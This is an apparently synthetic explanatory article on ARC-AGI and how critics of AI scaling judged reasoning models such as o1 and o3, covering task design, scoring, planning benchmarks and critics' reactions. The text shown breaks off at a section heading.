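# How critics of AI scaling responded to reasoning models and the ARC-AGI results, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

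## The ARC puzzles, the critics and reasoning models before September 2024

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. François Chollet, a Google researcher who had created the deep learning library Keras, published the first version in 2019. People find most of the puzzles easy, but large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, failed nearly all of them for years when asked for an answer directly. The AI industry's main strategy then was to train ever larger models on more text, and critics of this strategy cited ARC as evidence that size alone would not produce general intelligence.

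In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Other companies followed, and ARC scores rose fast. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of how robust those scores are, notes that by 2026 the best models had come close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. Two harder versions had appeared by then. People have disputed ever since whether the rising scores refuted the critics or whether the companies had quietly adopted what the critics said was missing.

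### What an ARC-AGI-1 task looks like

In each ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. One hidden rule turns the input grid of every pair into its output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and use it to draw the output for a new input grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, each cell takes one of ten values, and the solver has two attempts per test grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). An attempt counts only if every cell is right.

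ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a small example on two-by-two grids, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell. In the first pair, the input has a 1 in the top left corner, and the output has a 1 in all four cells. In the second pair, the input has a 4 in the bottom left corner, and the output is all 4s. The third pair follows the same pattern with a 6. The test input has an 8 in the bottom right corner, and the answer is a grid of four 8s.

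This simple example shows what the test measures. The coloured cell in the test grid is an 8 in the right column, but none of the three pairs contains an 8, and all three have their coloured cell in the left column. A solver that copies the output of the most similar pair therefore gets the answer wrong. A successful solver has to infer the rule "spread the one colour over the whole grid" and treat the particular colour and corner as irrelevant.

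Real tasks are larger and each follows a different rule, but they all rely on the same few basic concepts, which psychologists call core knowledge: objects, counting, symmetry, and inside and outside. Children have most of this knowledge by about age four. Knowing a language or facts about the world does not help solve the tasks.

The 1,000 tasks fall into four sets, and a score means little until one knows which set it comes from.

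| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, easier | Anyone | Learning the format and the core knowledge |
| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100, harder | ARC Prize, and the servers of companies whose models it tests | Scoring commercial models |
| Private evaluation | 100, harder | ARC Prize only | Scoring competition entries, offline |

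ARC Prize is the competition, and later the foundation, that Chollet started in June 2024 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. It offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. Commercial models run only on their makers' machines, so testing one means sending it the puzzles, and the organisers did not want to send the private ones. They created the semi-private set for this reason in mid-2024, according to *ARC-AGI-1*, ARC Prize's page on the first version.

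The sets have known faults. One hundred tasks is a small sample. By the end of 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 private-set scores to contestants, and each score leaked a little about the hidden tasks. Chollet and colleagues also suspected that the sets differ in difficulty, so a difference of a few points between scores on two sets should not be treated as meaningful.

Human performance is a little less clear than the slogan "easy for humans" implies. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. In a New York University study that assigned ten online workers to each public evaluation task, 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker. This shows that the tasks are solvable but does not measure how well the average worker did. The usual estimate of average human performance, about 85%, came from tasks in the easier training set.

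### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet released the puzzles with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He was reacting to AI researchers' practice of comparing machines with people at a particular skill, such as chess. A developer can get a system to nearly any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, but a system that plays chess well this way may be helpless at a new game. To measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, a tester has to limit the system's prior knowledge and practice and see how much new skill it gets out of them. In an ARC task, the demonstration pairs serve as the practice, and the rule is the skill to be acquired.

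Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who works on abstraction and analogy, drew three assumptions from the paper. Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), lists them as her reasons for liking the benchmark:

1. The solver needs little or no training on ARC-like puzzles, only core knowledge.
2. It needs only the handful of demonstrations that come with each task.
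3. It does not use large amounts of computation on a task. Chollet had put this one more tentatively, as something we might want of intelligent systems, and Mitchell thought it important.

The official scoring enforced very little of this. Within whatever limits a competition set, a program could train on a million home-made puzzles, spend hours on each task, and still get a high score without demonstrating intelligence in Chollet's sense.

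Another objection concerns Chollet's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, warns that his approach may tie the concept so tightly to one kind of abstraction puzzle that the test measures a knack for those puzzles. Chollet has never claimed that solving ARC amounts to AGI, but he did treat failure on it as telling, so he needed to rule out more mundane explanations. In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel offered one, that a language model receives the grid as a string of digits, which a person would struggle with too. Chollet answered that a model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks (that is, trained further on them) handles small variations of those tasks well, so it can read the grids. He said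 models fail because each new task is unfamiliar. His reply seems fair on whether models can read the format, but it leaves open whether they lacked spatial experience or some more general ability.

### The scores that made ARC an exhibit

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 0% on the public evaluation set. In 2024, GPT-4o, in which OpenAI had invested far more, scored 9% on the same set and 5% on the semi-private one. The testers just gave each model the puzzle and asked for the output grid.

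In 2020 the data science platform Kaggle hosted the first ARC competition. The winner scored about 20% on the private set using program search, which involves no learning, while no deep learning entry got above 1%. In program search, the programmer writes a library of small grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. The computer then tries combinations of them, keeps any that turn every demonstration input into the right output, and runs those on the test grid.

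ARC's organisers often add that plain enumeration of this sort could reach about 50%. That figure comes from pooling all entries to the 2020 competition, in which 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team. No single program scored that high, and the pool benefits from hindsight because nobody had to pick the right answer out of the rival ones. The best single entry that relied on brute-force search scored 40%, which was still comfortably more than the most advanced language models of the day scored when answering directly.

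The same 49% is also evidence against the benchmark. If mindless enumeration can solve about half the tasks, those tasks are a weak test of intelligence. Chollet and colleagues conceded this when they explained why they were building a second version.

In the summer of 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the demonstration pairs, and asked the model to repair the most promising failures. He scored 43% on the semi-private set with a model that scored 5% when asked directly. Other teams used test-time training, which means fine-tuning a model separately on each puzzle's demonstrations, expanded with artificial variations, before it answers. The best of these teams had reached 55.5% on the private set by the time the competition closed in November. Models that predicted the grid directly without this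 step had never scored above 11%.

Mitchell was surprised that these methods did so well, and somewhat disappointed. Between them, they used extra training on ARC-like puzzles, extra demonstrations, and large numbers of candidate answers per task, each of which broke one of her three assumptions. Chollet found the methods encouraging because he had argued since 2019 that the way to solve ARC was to let a neural network guide a program search.

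### From pretraining to reasoning models

Greenblatt's result depended on using more computation when answering, which reasoning models also do. Understanding what changed with these models requires first knowing how developers make an ordinary language model.

Most of the work of building a language model is pretraining. Developers run an enormous quantity of text through a neural network that predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and they slightly adjust the network's internal numbers after each error. Between 2019 and 2024, the standard way to get a better model was to pretrain a bigger network on more text with more computing power. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) calls this pretraining scaling, and it is what critics of "scaling" objected to.

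In 2022 researchers found that models answer many questions better if the prompt gets them to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. This helps partly because a standard language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, so writing out steps lets it do more calculation before answering, and each step becomes part of the input for the next.

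A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to do this well through reinforcement learning, which is learning from trial and reward. They give the model problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the kinds of text that ended in a correct answer more likely and the kinds that ended in a wrong one less likely. Researchers call the automatic check a verifiable reward. This training works best where answers are clearly right or wrong, which is one reason mathematics and programming improved first.

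Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to building the model. Mitchell illustrates the difference with older systems. A network that recognises handwritten characters takes a lot of training and then classifies each new character almost instantly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had no training in this sense but did an immense amount of searching at every move. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, did a lot of both, and Mitchell groups o1 and its successor o3 with it.

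A user can use more test-time compute by letting the model write a longer chain of thought or by asking the same question many times. Each independent attempt is a sample. One way to choose among samples is majority voting, which submits the most frequent answer, such as a grid that four out of six samples produce. This works only when the right answer is also the most common one. A reliable checker is much more powerful because it can pick out a single correct answer among a thousand wrong ones. Greenblatt had a partial checker because he could run a program on the demonstration pairs to see whether it reproduced them, which isn't possible with an output grid alone.

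When a system can search for solutions, a percentage score means little on its own. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85% if it tried about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. They concluded that a score reflects both the method and its budget.

### What the critics held

Chollet later summarised his view of language models before o1 as "memorize, fetch, apply", in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In his view, a model stores millions of small solution programs from its training text, finds the one that matches the prompt, and runs it, but does not assemble a new one when none fits. His favourite example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. He told Patel that models could handle shifts of three or five because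 those are common in online examples, but failed at nine, although the procedure is the same.

Patel disagreed strongly, and his best counterexample was a Google experiment with its Gemini 1.5 model. Given a grammar book and dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, the model could translate into it, which Patel argued was new learning. Chollet replied that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its vast training data. This answer is weak because nobody outside the company could search the training data to check it, and a critic can give the same answer to any success. To his credit, Chollet had built a test on which his theory could fail, and he told Patel he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that were truly new relative to its training. He doubted that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one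 did, he said, we would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, provided nobody had trained it on material designed to anticipate the test.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, had been making a related argument since the 1990s. In an early experiment, he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples, and they failed to copy odd ones. He concluded that networks generalise well to cases that resemble their training data but badly to cases outside that range, or "out of distribution". He argued that more data would extend the range without removing the limit. His remedy was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

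Mitchell wanted systems tested on variations of the same puzzle, because a system that solves one puzzle about symmetry may not have the concept of symmetry. She and her colleagues built ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style tasks in which each group varies a single concept. Compared with Marcus, she was less inclined to say what language models could never do and more skeptical of conclusions drawn from a single accuracy figure.

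Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, worked on automated planning, the study of how machines find sequences of actions that reach a goal. He described language models as engines of approximate retrieval. His group tested them on problems about stacking blocks, and accuracy fell to almost nothing when the objects and actions were renamed, a change that would not affect a program that really plans. He thought the models were useful for proposing plans as long as a separate, reliable program checked them, which is close to what Greenblatt did with Python.

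Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the design of LLMs. He argued that a model that generates one token at a time can make a mistake at each one, so errors accumulate in long answers. He also argued that such a model uses the same amount of computation per token on a hard question as on an easy one. He wanted systems that learn an internal model of the physical world and use it to plan, and he advised students not to work on LLMs.

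Reasoning models bear on these claims differently. They most directly challenge LeCun's complaint about fixed effort, because a long chain of thought lets a model spend more effort on a harder question. Marcus's claim about distribution is much harder to test without knowing what a company trained its model on.

Patel also told Chollet what believers in scaling were saying to him in private. Many agreed that the models lacked a way to adapt or think longer while answering, but they saw it as a fairly simple addition to a large pretrained model. Chollet replied that this missing ability "is everything." The two camps agreed to a surprising extent about what was missing, but disagreed about how hard it would be to add and who could claim the credit afterwards.

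The critics soon had support from inside the industry for their doubts about pretraining alone. In November 2024, two months after o1 came out, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, as saying that the gains from bigger pretraining runs had levelled off. The ARC Prize Foundation maintained in 2026 that even the newest models still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answer without test-time reasoning. The foundation has an interest in that conclusion. If it is correct, the critics were right about the models they were looking at in 2024, but OpenAI was already selling reasoning models by the time the press reported the slowdown.

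## September to December 2024: o1 and the charge that it memorizes reasoning

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024 in two early versions, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. ARC Prize published the first ARC scores a day later in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Its testers gave every model the same plain prompt they had used for GPT-4o.

| Model | Minutes per task | Semi-private evaluation | Public evaluation |
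|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 4.2 | 18% | 21.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 14% | 21% |
| o1-mini | 3.0 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.5% | 8% |

ARC Prize judged o1-preview about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model from Anthropic that answered in less than a tenth of the time. That was true on the public tasks. On the semi-private tasks, which are unpublished, o1-preview solved four more out of 100, a lead too small to draw conclusions from. Its score also fell by a smaller share than any other model's between the public and unpublished tasks, which is slight evidence against the view that it depended more than the others on memorized material. Its semi-private score was more than three times that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous best model.

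The full version of o1 came out on 5 December. Mike Knoop's list of scores, reprinted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, gives 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 Pro, which used more computation. The list mixes the sets (its 21% for o1-preview is the public score and its 5% for GPT-4o the semi-private one), so it gives only a rough idea of the pace of progress. Chollet and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet beaten the benchmark "as of December 5, 2024".

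### From memorized answers to memorized reasoning

ARC Prize had to explain why o1-preview failed about four in five puzzles of a kind that people find easy, even though OpenAI had reported impressive results for o1 in competition mathematics and programming.

ARC Prize inferred that OpenAI had trained o1 by generating large numbers of artificial chains of thought and rewarding the good ones, using automatic checks in mathematics and code and probably human labels elsewhere. A model trained this way should rarely make mistakes on problems whose sequence of steps was well covered in training, but should struggle when a problem needs a sequence that nobody has written down. ARC Prize described this as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". It considered the shift important, but thought OpenAI was still improving scores in the old way, by expanding the training data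 to cover more cases.

A system that has memorized answers can multiply 17 by 24 only if it has seen that problem before. One that has memorized long multiplication can multiply numbers it has never seen, but it gets stuck on a problem for which it has no procedure. Most people would call the second system competent at arithmetic, so critics who say o1 memorizes reasoning are already conceding that it has considerable ability.

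Gary Marcus similarly argued that o1 seemed to depend heavily on synthetic data, which is easier to produce in some fields, such as parts of mathematics, than in others (Marcus, 2024). On X he repeated his caution that language models are not AGI. He called the model impressive, according to The Decoder's *Users share initial reactions to OpenAI's new "o1" AI model*, but complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about how it worked and how it scored. The complaint was fair, but the secrecy also hampered the critics' explanation, because without the training chains nobody outside OpenAI could check whether o1 was recalling a line of reasoning or constructing one.

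ARC Prize also conceded, in tension with its own slogan, that a model that writes intermediate steps can combine pieces of its memorized programs into something that fits the task, "achieving adaptation". It believed that repeated chains of thought "genuinely" improve generalization, and compared them with test-time training, though it thought both methods remained limited. But it predicted that systems like o1 would fail on problems that require "brand new reasoning on the fly". It gave no way of telling brand new reasoning from a new combination of old parts, a distinction that matters because much human reasoning is presumably the latter.

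Novelty may not have been the only obstacle. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, found that GPT-4o could not extract cell colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and did so badly even at 8 by 8. It also made frequent off-by-one errors when it wrote code to manipulate grids. If o1 had inherited some of this spatial weakness, it would score worse on ARC than on algebra even if it could reason equally well about both.

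### Accuracy against computation

At launch OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy was roughly *a* + *b* log₂ *C*, where *C* is the computation spent on answering. Each doubling of *C* added about *b* percentage points, so each further point took more computation than the last.

Many readers took the chart as a sign that OpenAI could reach general intelligence by spending more on compute. ARC Prize replied that blind search produces the same kind of curve. Suppose a library contains 100 grid operations. There are 10,000 possible two-step programs and a million three-step programs, so each extra step multiplies the work by 100. If each extra step also makes a similar number of new tasks solvable, accuracy rises steadily while the computation required grows exponentially.

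The comparison was with an experiment from that summer, in which Ryan Greenblatt plotted accuracy against the number of Python programs that GPT-4o wrote for each puzzle. With his best prompt, 1,024 programs per puzzle solved 30% of a sample of public evaluation tasks and 2,048 solved 34%. The fitted line rose about three percentage points per doubling. His full method used about 8,000 programs per puzzle, including about 3,000 attempts to repair earlier failures, and reached 50%. Greenblatt estimated that he would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

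Extending Greenblatt's trend line to 85% gives roughly ARC Prize's estimate of 100 million programs per task. His repair step fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures, so the initial programs would have to solve about 81% of tasks to reach 85% overall. Going from 34% to 81% at three points per doubling takes nearly 16 doublings, which would increase the number of programs from 2,048 to about 110 million. Greenblatt doubted that the trend would hold that far.

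The comparison supports ARC Prize's warning that a rising curve alone is not evidence of intelligence. But good and bad methods can produce curves with the same shape that start at very different levels, so the comparison does not show that o1 was searching blindly. Greenblatt noted that 6,000 random Python programs would fail. His method worked because GPT-4o's guesses were already close to the right program, and he argued that the model must be learning something from each puzzle's examples. Better prompts and grid descriptions also helped a lot. A mix of his prompts reached 37% with about 5,000 programs, while his first prompt alone would have needed around 43,000.

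Chollet kept making the comparison with brute force. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025), a paper on a programming language for neural networks, quotes him as saying in an interview that even "extremely crude" program search could solve ARC at human level, given the right programming language for describing grids. Most of the difficulty is in designing that language. The paper proposes a sensible test, which is that if neural guidance is a real breakthrough, later systems should need orders of magnitude less computation for the same result.

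ARC Prize also complained that OpenAI had fixed the amount of computation o1 used to reason and had not disclosed it, so users could not increase it or account for it when comparing scores. ARC Prize predicted that charts of accuracy against computation would soon become common.

Marcus doubted that the line would continue for long. He called it "HIGHLY speculative" that a system that does clever things in seconds would do amazing things in a month, and said he had seen no data comparing a week's run with a minute's. A month is about 43,000 minutes, or about 15 doublings of a one-minute run. Even with diminishing returns, 15 doublings would bring large gains if the curve held, but in September 2024 OpenAI had not shown that it would.

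### Planning with the names changed

Subbarao Kambhampati's group already had a better test for separating recall from reasoning. Blocksworld is a set of block-stacking problems, and the group's Mystery Blocksworld restates them in misleading words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and "block A is on block B" becomes "object a craves object b". The group feared that OpenAI had trained on this published version, so it wrote a new one that replaces the words with random strings of letters and digits.

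Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran the tests within about a week of o1's release. ("LRM", for large reasoning model, is their term for o1 and its kind.)

| Version of Blocksworld | Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| Misleading words | 600 | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Random strings | 600 | 0% | 37.3% |
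| Ordinary words, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | – | 23.6% |

The random-string results are the hardest to explain as simple memorization. The strings were new, yet o1-preview solved 224 problems where earlier models had solved none. It may have memorized how to stack blocks and matched that procedure to the strings, but earlier models had been very poor at this matching. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems with misleading words, even when the researchers gave it a complete translation back into blocks. However, changing only the names cut o1-preview's score from 98% to 37%. The results suggest something between recall and reliable reasoning, which is roughly where the researchers placed o1.

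o1-preview struggled as much with longer plans as with strange words. Each of the 110 larger problems needed at least 20 moves, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. The number of reasoning tokens it used grew with the length of the plan and then levelled off. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped this number in the preview version, in which case the full model might do better.

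This bears on Yann LeCun's complaint about fixed effort, which he had repeated in slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, before o1 existed. LeCun (2024) also wrote in them that language models "do not really reason" or plan. The complaint about effort applied to o1 only beyond the point where its effort levelled off. His claim about reasoning could still be right for other reasons, and the failures on long plans gave it some support.

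o1 was worse still at recognising when no plan exists. The researchers altered 100 of the small problems to make the goal impossible, for example by asking for block C on block D and block D on block C at once. The model recognised 27 of them, returned an empty plan for 19, and gave a full and necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. With random strings it recognised only 16%, and it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never spotted an impossible problem, so even this was progress of a sort. In one case o1 defended a bad answer by claiming that a block two levels above another counted as being "on" it.

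Testing o1-preview on a hundred problems cost $42.12, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 small problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost and with a guarantee that its plans were correct. The comparison is somewhat harsh on o1, which can read a problem in plain English, while Fast Downward needs the problem written in a formal notation. The researchers answered that an ordinary language model could translate the problems cheaply.

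A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported uneven results on a wider range of problems. o1-preview solved 94% of problems about delivering packages, but 52% when random strings replaced the words. It solved 12.7% of puzzles from Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes around a grid, while the earlier model that had done best on Blocksworld solved none. On one test of planning trips between cities, it scored 4%, below the previous record.

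The researchers then put o1-preview in a loop with a program that checks each plan and sends back the errors. Over seven rounds, accuracy on the large Blocksworld problems rose from 24% to 98%, and the cost rose from $52 to $139. Accuracy on Sokoban rose from 13% to 44%. Kambhampati had long recommended this arrangement for ordinary language models, and the results support his advice fairly well. They also reflect well on o1, since a checker can help a system succeed within seven rounds only if its proposals are already close. Reasoning models were not always worth the extra expense. On a calendar-scheduling test, the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with a checker, while o1-mini alone reached 94% and cost slightly more.

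Both papers describe earlier language models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an "approximate reasoner" that is fundamentally different in nature. ARC Prize, which assessed o1 in the same month, had placed it inside the old paradigm. Kambhampati's group had run the more detailed experiments and judged o1 more favorably.

### The September argument after o3

In September, ARC Prize expected systems like o1 to keep struggling with problems that require new reasoning. On 20 December, it announced that o3-preview, the next model in the series, had scored 76% on the semi-private set within the official cost limit. ARC Prize changed both its forecast and its diagnosis, writing that language models had long lacked the ability to recombine what they know into a new program, and that "the o series of models fixes that." The series includes o1, which ARC Prize had said in September was only memorizing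 its reasoning.

The reversal may be smaller than it first appeared. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three quarters of ARC's public training tasks, and it later released a different model as o3. That model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium in tests The Decoder reported. Both scores are far below the preview's but more than double o1-preview's 18%, so the prediction looks wrong even by the released model's results.

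Nothing has refuted ARC Prize's figure of 100 million programs as an estimate for GPT-4o writing Python. But it failed as a reason to think that generating many candidates could not beat ARC, because it in effect assumed that the quality of the guesses would stay the same. OpenAI improved the guesses and took at most 1,024 samples per task.

ARC Prize's remarks on measurement held up much better. The more expensive o3-preview run used 172 times as much computation as the cheaper one and scored 12 percentage points higher, and from then on ARC Prize required a cost alongside every score. Its slogan "new ideas are needed" is harder to judge. ARC Prize presented o3 as proof of the slogan, arguing that nobody could have reached such scores by enlarging GPT-4. But in September it had said that new ideas were needed beyond o1, and OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 differed from o1. If the difference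 was mostly more of the same training, the slogan was wrong about o3.

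## 20 December 2024: the o3 score and the first reactions

OpenAI announced o3 in a live stream on the last of its "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of product announcements before Christmas. Mark Chen, senior vice president of research, first showed results in mathematics, science and programming. Then Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said his organisation had verified a new record. The programmer Simon Willison took notes during the stream and described Kamradt's chart in *Live blog* (Willison, 2024). It showed the best version of o1 at 32% on the semi-private tasks, and two results for o3, 75.7% and 87.5%. The previous record on those tasks was 53.6%, set by the contestant Jeremy Berman.

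Willison also noted Kamradt's claim that a model had beaten the top human result for the first time. That can't be right as stated, because the two people who tried the comparable private tasks had scored higher than the model. Kamradt probably meant that the model had beaten the usual 85% estimate for an average person.

### How ARC Prize ran the test

ARC Prize tested the system, now usually called o3-preview, on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. OpenAI chose the two compute settings, a lower one with six attempts, or samples, per task and a higher one with 1,024.

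| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

Both semi-private runs work out at about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the upper setting bought more attempts and not longer ones. (The scores are not whole numbers because some tasks have more than one test grid.)

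Unlike contestants such as Greenblatt, OpenAI had not put a lot of work into its prompt. Kamradt's first thought on seeing it was "That's it?" The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the first reactions, quotes the core of the prompt in *o3, Oh My*: "Find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid."

Chollet and his fellow organisers also treated a result as overfit to published puzzles if its semi-private and public scores differed by more than ten percentage points. The gaps for o3-preview were seven and four points. This check is fairly loose, and it compares only the two evaluation sets, so it could not show how much o3-preview's scores depended on the ARC training tasks OpenAI had used.

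Only the lower setting qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The rule, as quoted by Interconnects, limited running costs to $10,000 for all 500 tasks. ARC Prize originally priced the public run at $6,677, and the semi-private run cost about $20 a task. Together, the two runs cost under $9,000 at the lower setting, while the upper setting went far over the limit.

o3 could not win the $600,000 prize at either setting, although its higher score of 87.5% was above the required 85%. The contest had closed on 10 November. Entries had to solve the fully private tasks on a machine with a single graphics processor, a 12-hour limit and no internet connection, and winners had to publish their code. o3 ran only on OpenAI's servers, and the company was not offering to publish it. Chollet and colleagues put the computing budget for a contest entry at about $10, a thousandth of what the public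 leaderboard allowed.

The organisers had planned for this split. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* predicted that a conceptual breakthrough on the leaderboard would soon lead to high scores in the main contest too, because "existence proofs are powerful". Scores in the main contest were already rising without o3. On the day of the announcement, ARC Prize disclosed that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could reach 81% on the private tasks. If that figure was calculated like the pooled 49% for 2020, it overstates how well the entries performed. Even so, both o3 and the contest entries were making the first version of the test less useful.

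### Chollet's concession and his caveats

Chollet, who had recently left Google, called o3's score "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that the numbers "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute". He described o3 as able to adapt to unfamiliar tasks and as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on ARC. In his view, it had fixed the basic limitation of language models, which was that they could not recombine what they know while answering. He told readers to revise all their intuitions about what AI could do.

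In June, Chollet had doubted that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. Six months later, o3 passed that mark on its upper setting and missed it by about four points on its lower one. Chollet could still argue that o3 was no longer a plain LLM. He suggested that it searched among possible chains of thought while another model judged which were promising, which would make it similar to the guided program search he had recommended since 2019, but he admitted that this was speculation. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, whom Zvi quotes, said that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning and that o3 came from scaling up that training, which, if right, would mean Chollet's forecast was wrong.

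The same uncertainty applies to Chollet's remark about scale. He wrote that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results", and that o3 proved "architecture is everything". The first claim is plausible because ARC scores had risen little from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. But nobody had tested it, and according to McAleese, OpenAI had changed the training and left the architecture largely unchanged.

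Chollet also wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet," noting that it still failed some very easy tasks. At the higher compute setting, it missed 34 of the 400 public tasks. In one of these, the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses, a rule most people see at a glance.

He had two further objections, both based on his guess about how o3 worked. A Python program can be run to check whether it reproduces the demonstration grids, but a plan written in English has to be judged, and that judgment may be wrong on unfamiliar material. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought written or labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had taught itself by playing.

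His other caveat was that early tests suggested o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version he was preparing, even with the upper setting's budget, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He then proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This standard is reasonable but hard to apply, because it has no fixed pass mark and a sufficiently inventive puzzle-maker can keep finding such tasks for a long time.

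In December, Chollet called o3 "a big milestone on the way towards AGI" (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*). That fits what he had told Patel in June a high score would mean, which suggests he had not changed his standard.

### Marcus on the demonstration

Gary Marcus replied the next day in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, calling the best results "truly impressive" and the event "a carefully curated demo". OpenAI had picked what to show, and the public could not try the model, though safety researchers could apply for early access. Marcus recalled earlier OpenAI demonstrations, such as a robot hand with a Rubik's Cube in 2019, that had never become anything people could test. He acknowledged that Chollet and his partner had arguably provided an outside check, but only on a single kind of task.

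Marcus's main argument extended his September point about o1 and synthetic data. Nearly everything in the stream was mathematics, programming or ARC-style puzzles, where a developer can generate practice problems in advance, and he saw no evidence that o3 would work reliably in open-ended situations. ARC fits his description, since Chollet and colleagues mention a public collection of 400,000 artificial ARC-like tasks. But contestants had trained on such material all year and the best had reached only about 55%, so synthetic puzzles alone do not explain o3's 87.5%.

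Some people who were much more excited about o3 had noticed the same unevenness. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 72% on a test of fixing real software bugs and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and extremely hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told The Obsolete Newsletter that far more people could match the software score than the FrontierMath score.

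Marcus said that passing ARC "may be necessary but certainly not sufficient" for AGI, and he noted that Chollet agreed. He was less convincing when he argued that OpenAI would have called a truly robust model GPT-5, because companies choose names for many reasons.

### Mitchell on abstraction

Melanie Mitchell found the performance "quite amazing", but in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she objected that the amount of computation broke one of the assumptions that had attracted her to ARC. OpenAI's use of ARC training tasks also fit poorly with her assumption about practice. As far as she could tell, o3 did use only the few demonstrations supplied with each task.

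She cared more about whether o3 had grasped the concepts behind the puzzles. Her example was a DeepMind network that had learned to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The network scored very well, but it played dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned to match patterns of pixels to moves without learning the concept of a paddle.

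Mitchell left open whether o3 was like this, a question that experiments could answer more directly than those raised by other early critics. She proposed testing it on variations of puzzles it had solved and on the same concepts outside ARC, and studying how it worked inside. She also wanted the next benchmark to have more than 100 private tasks and separate categories for different computing budgets.

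### The claim that there was no wall

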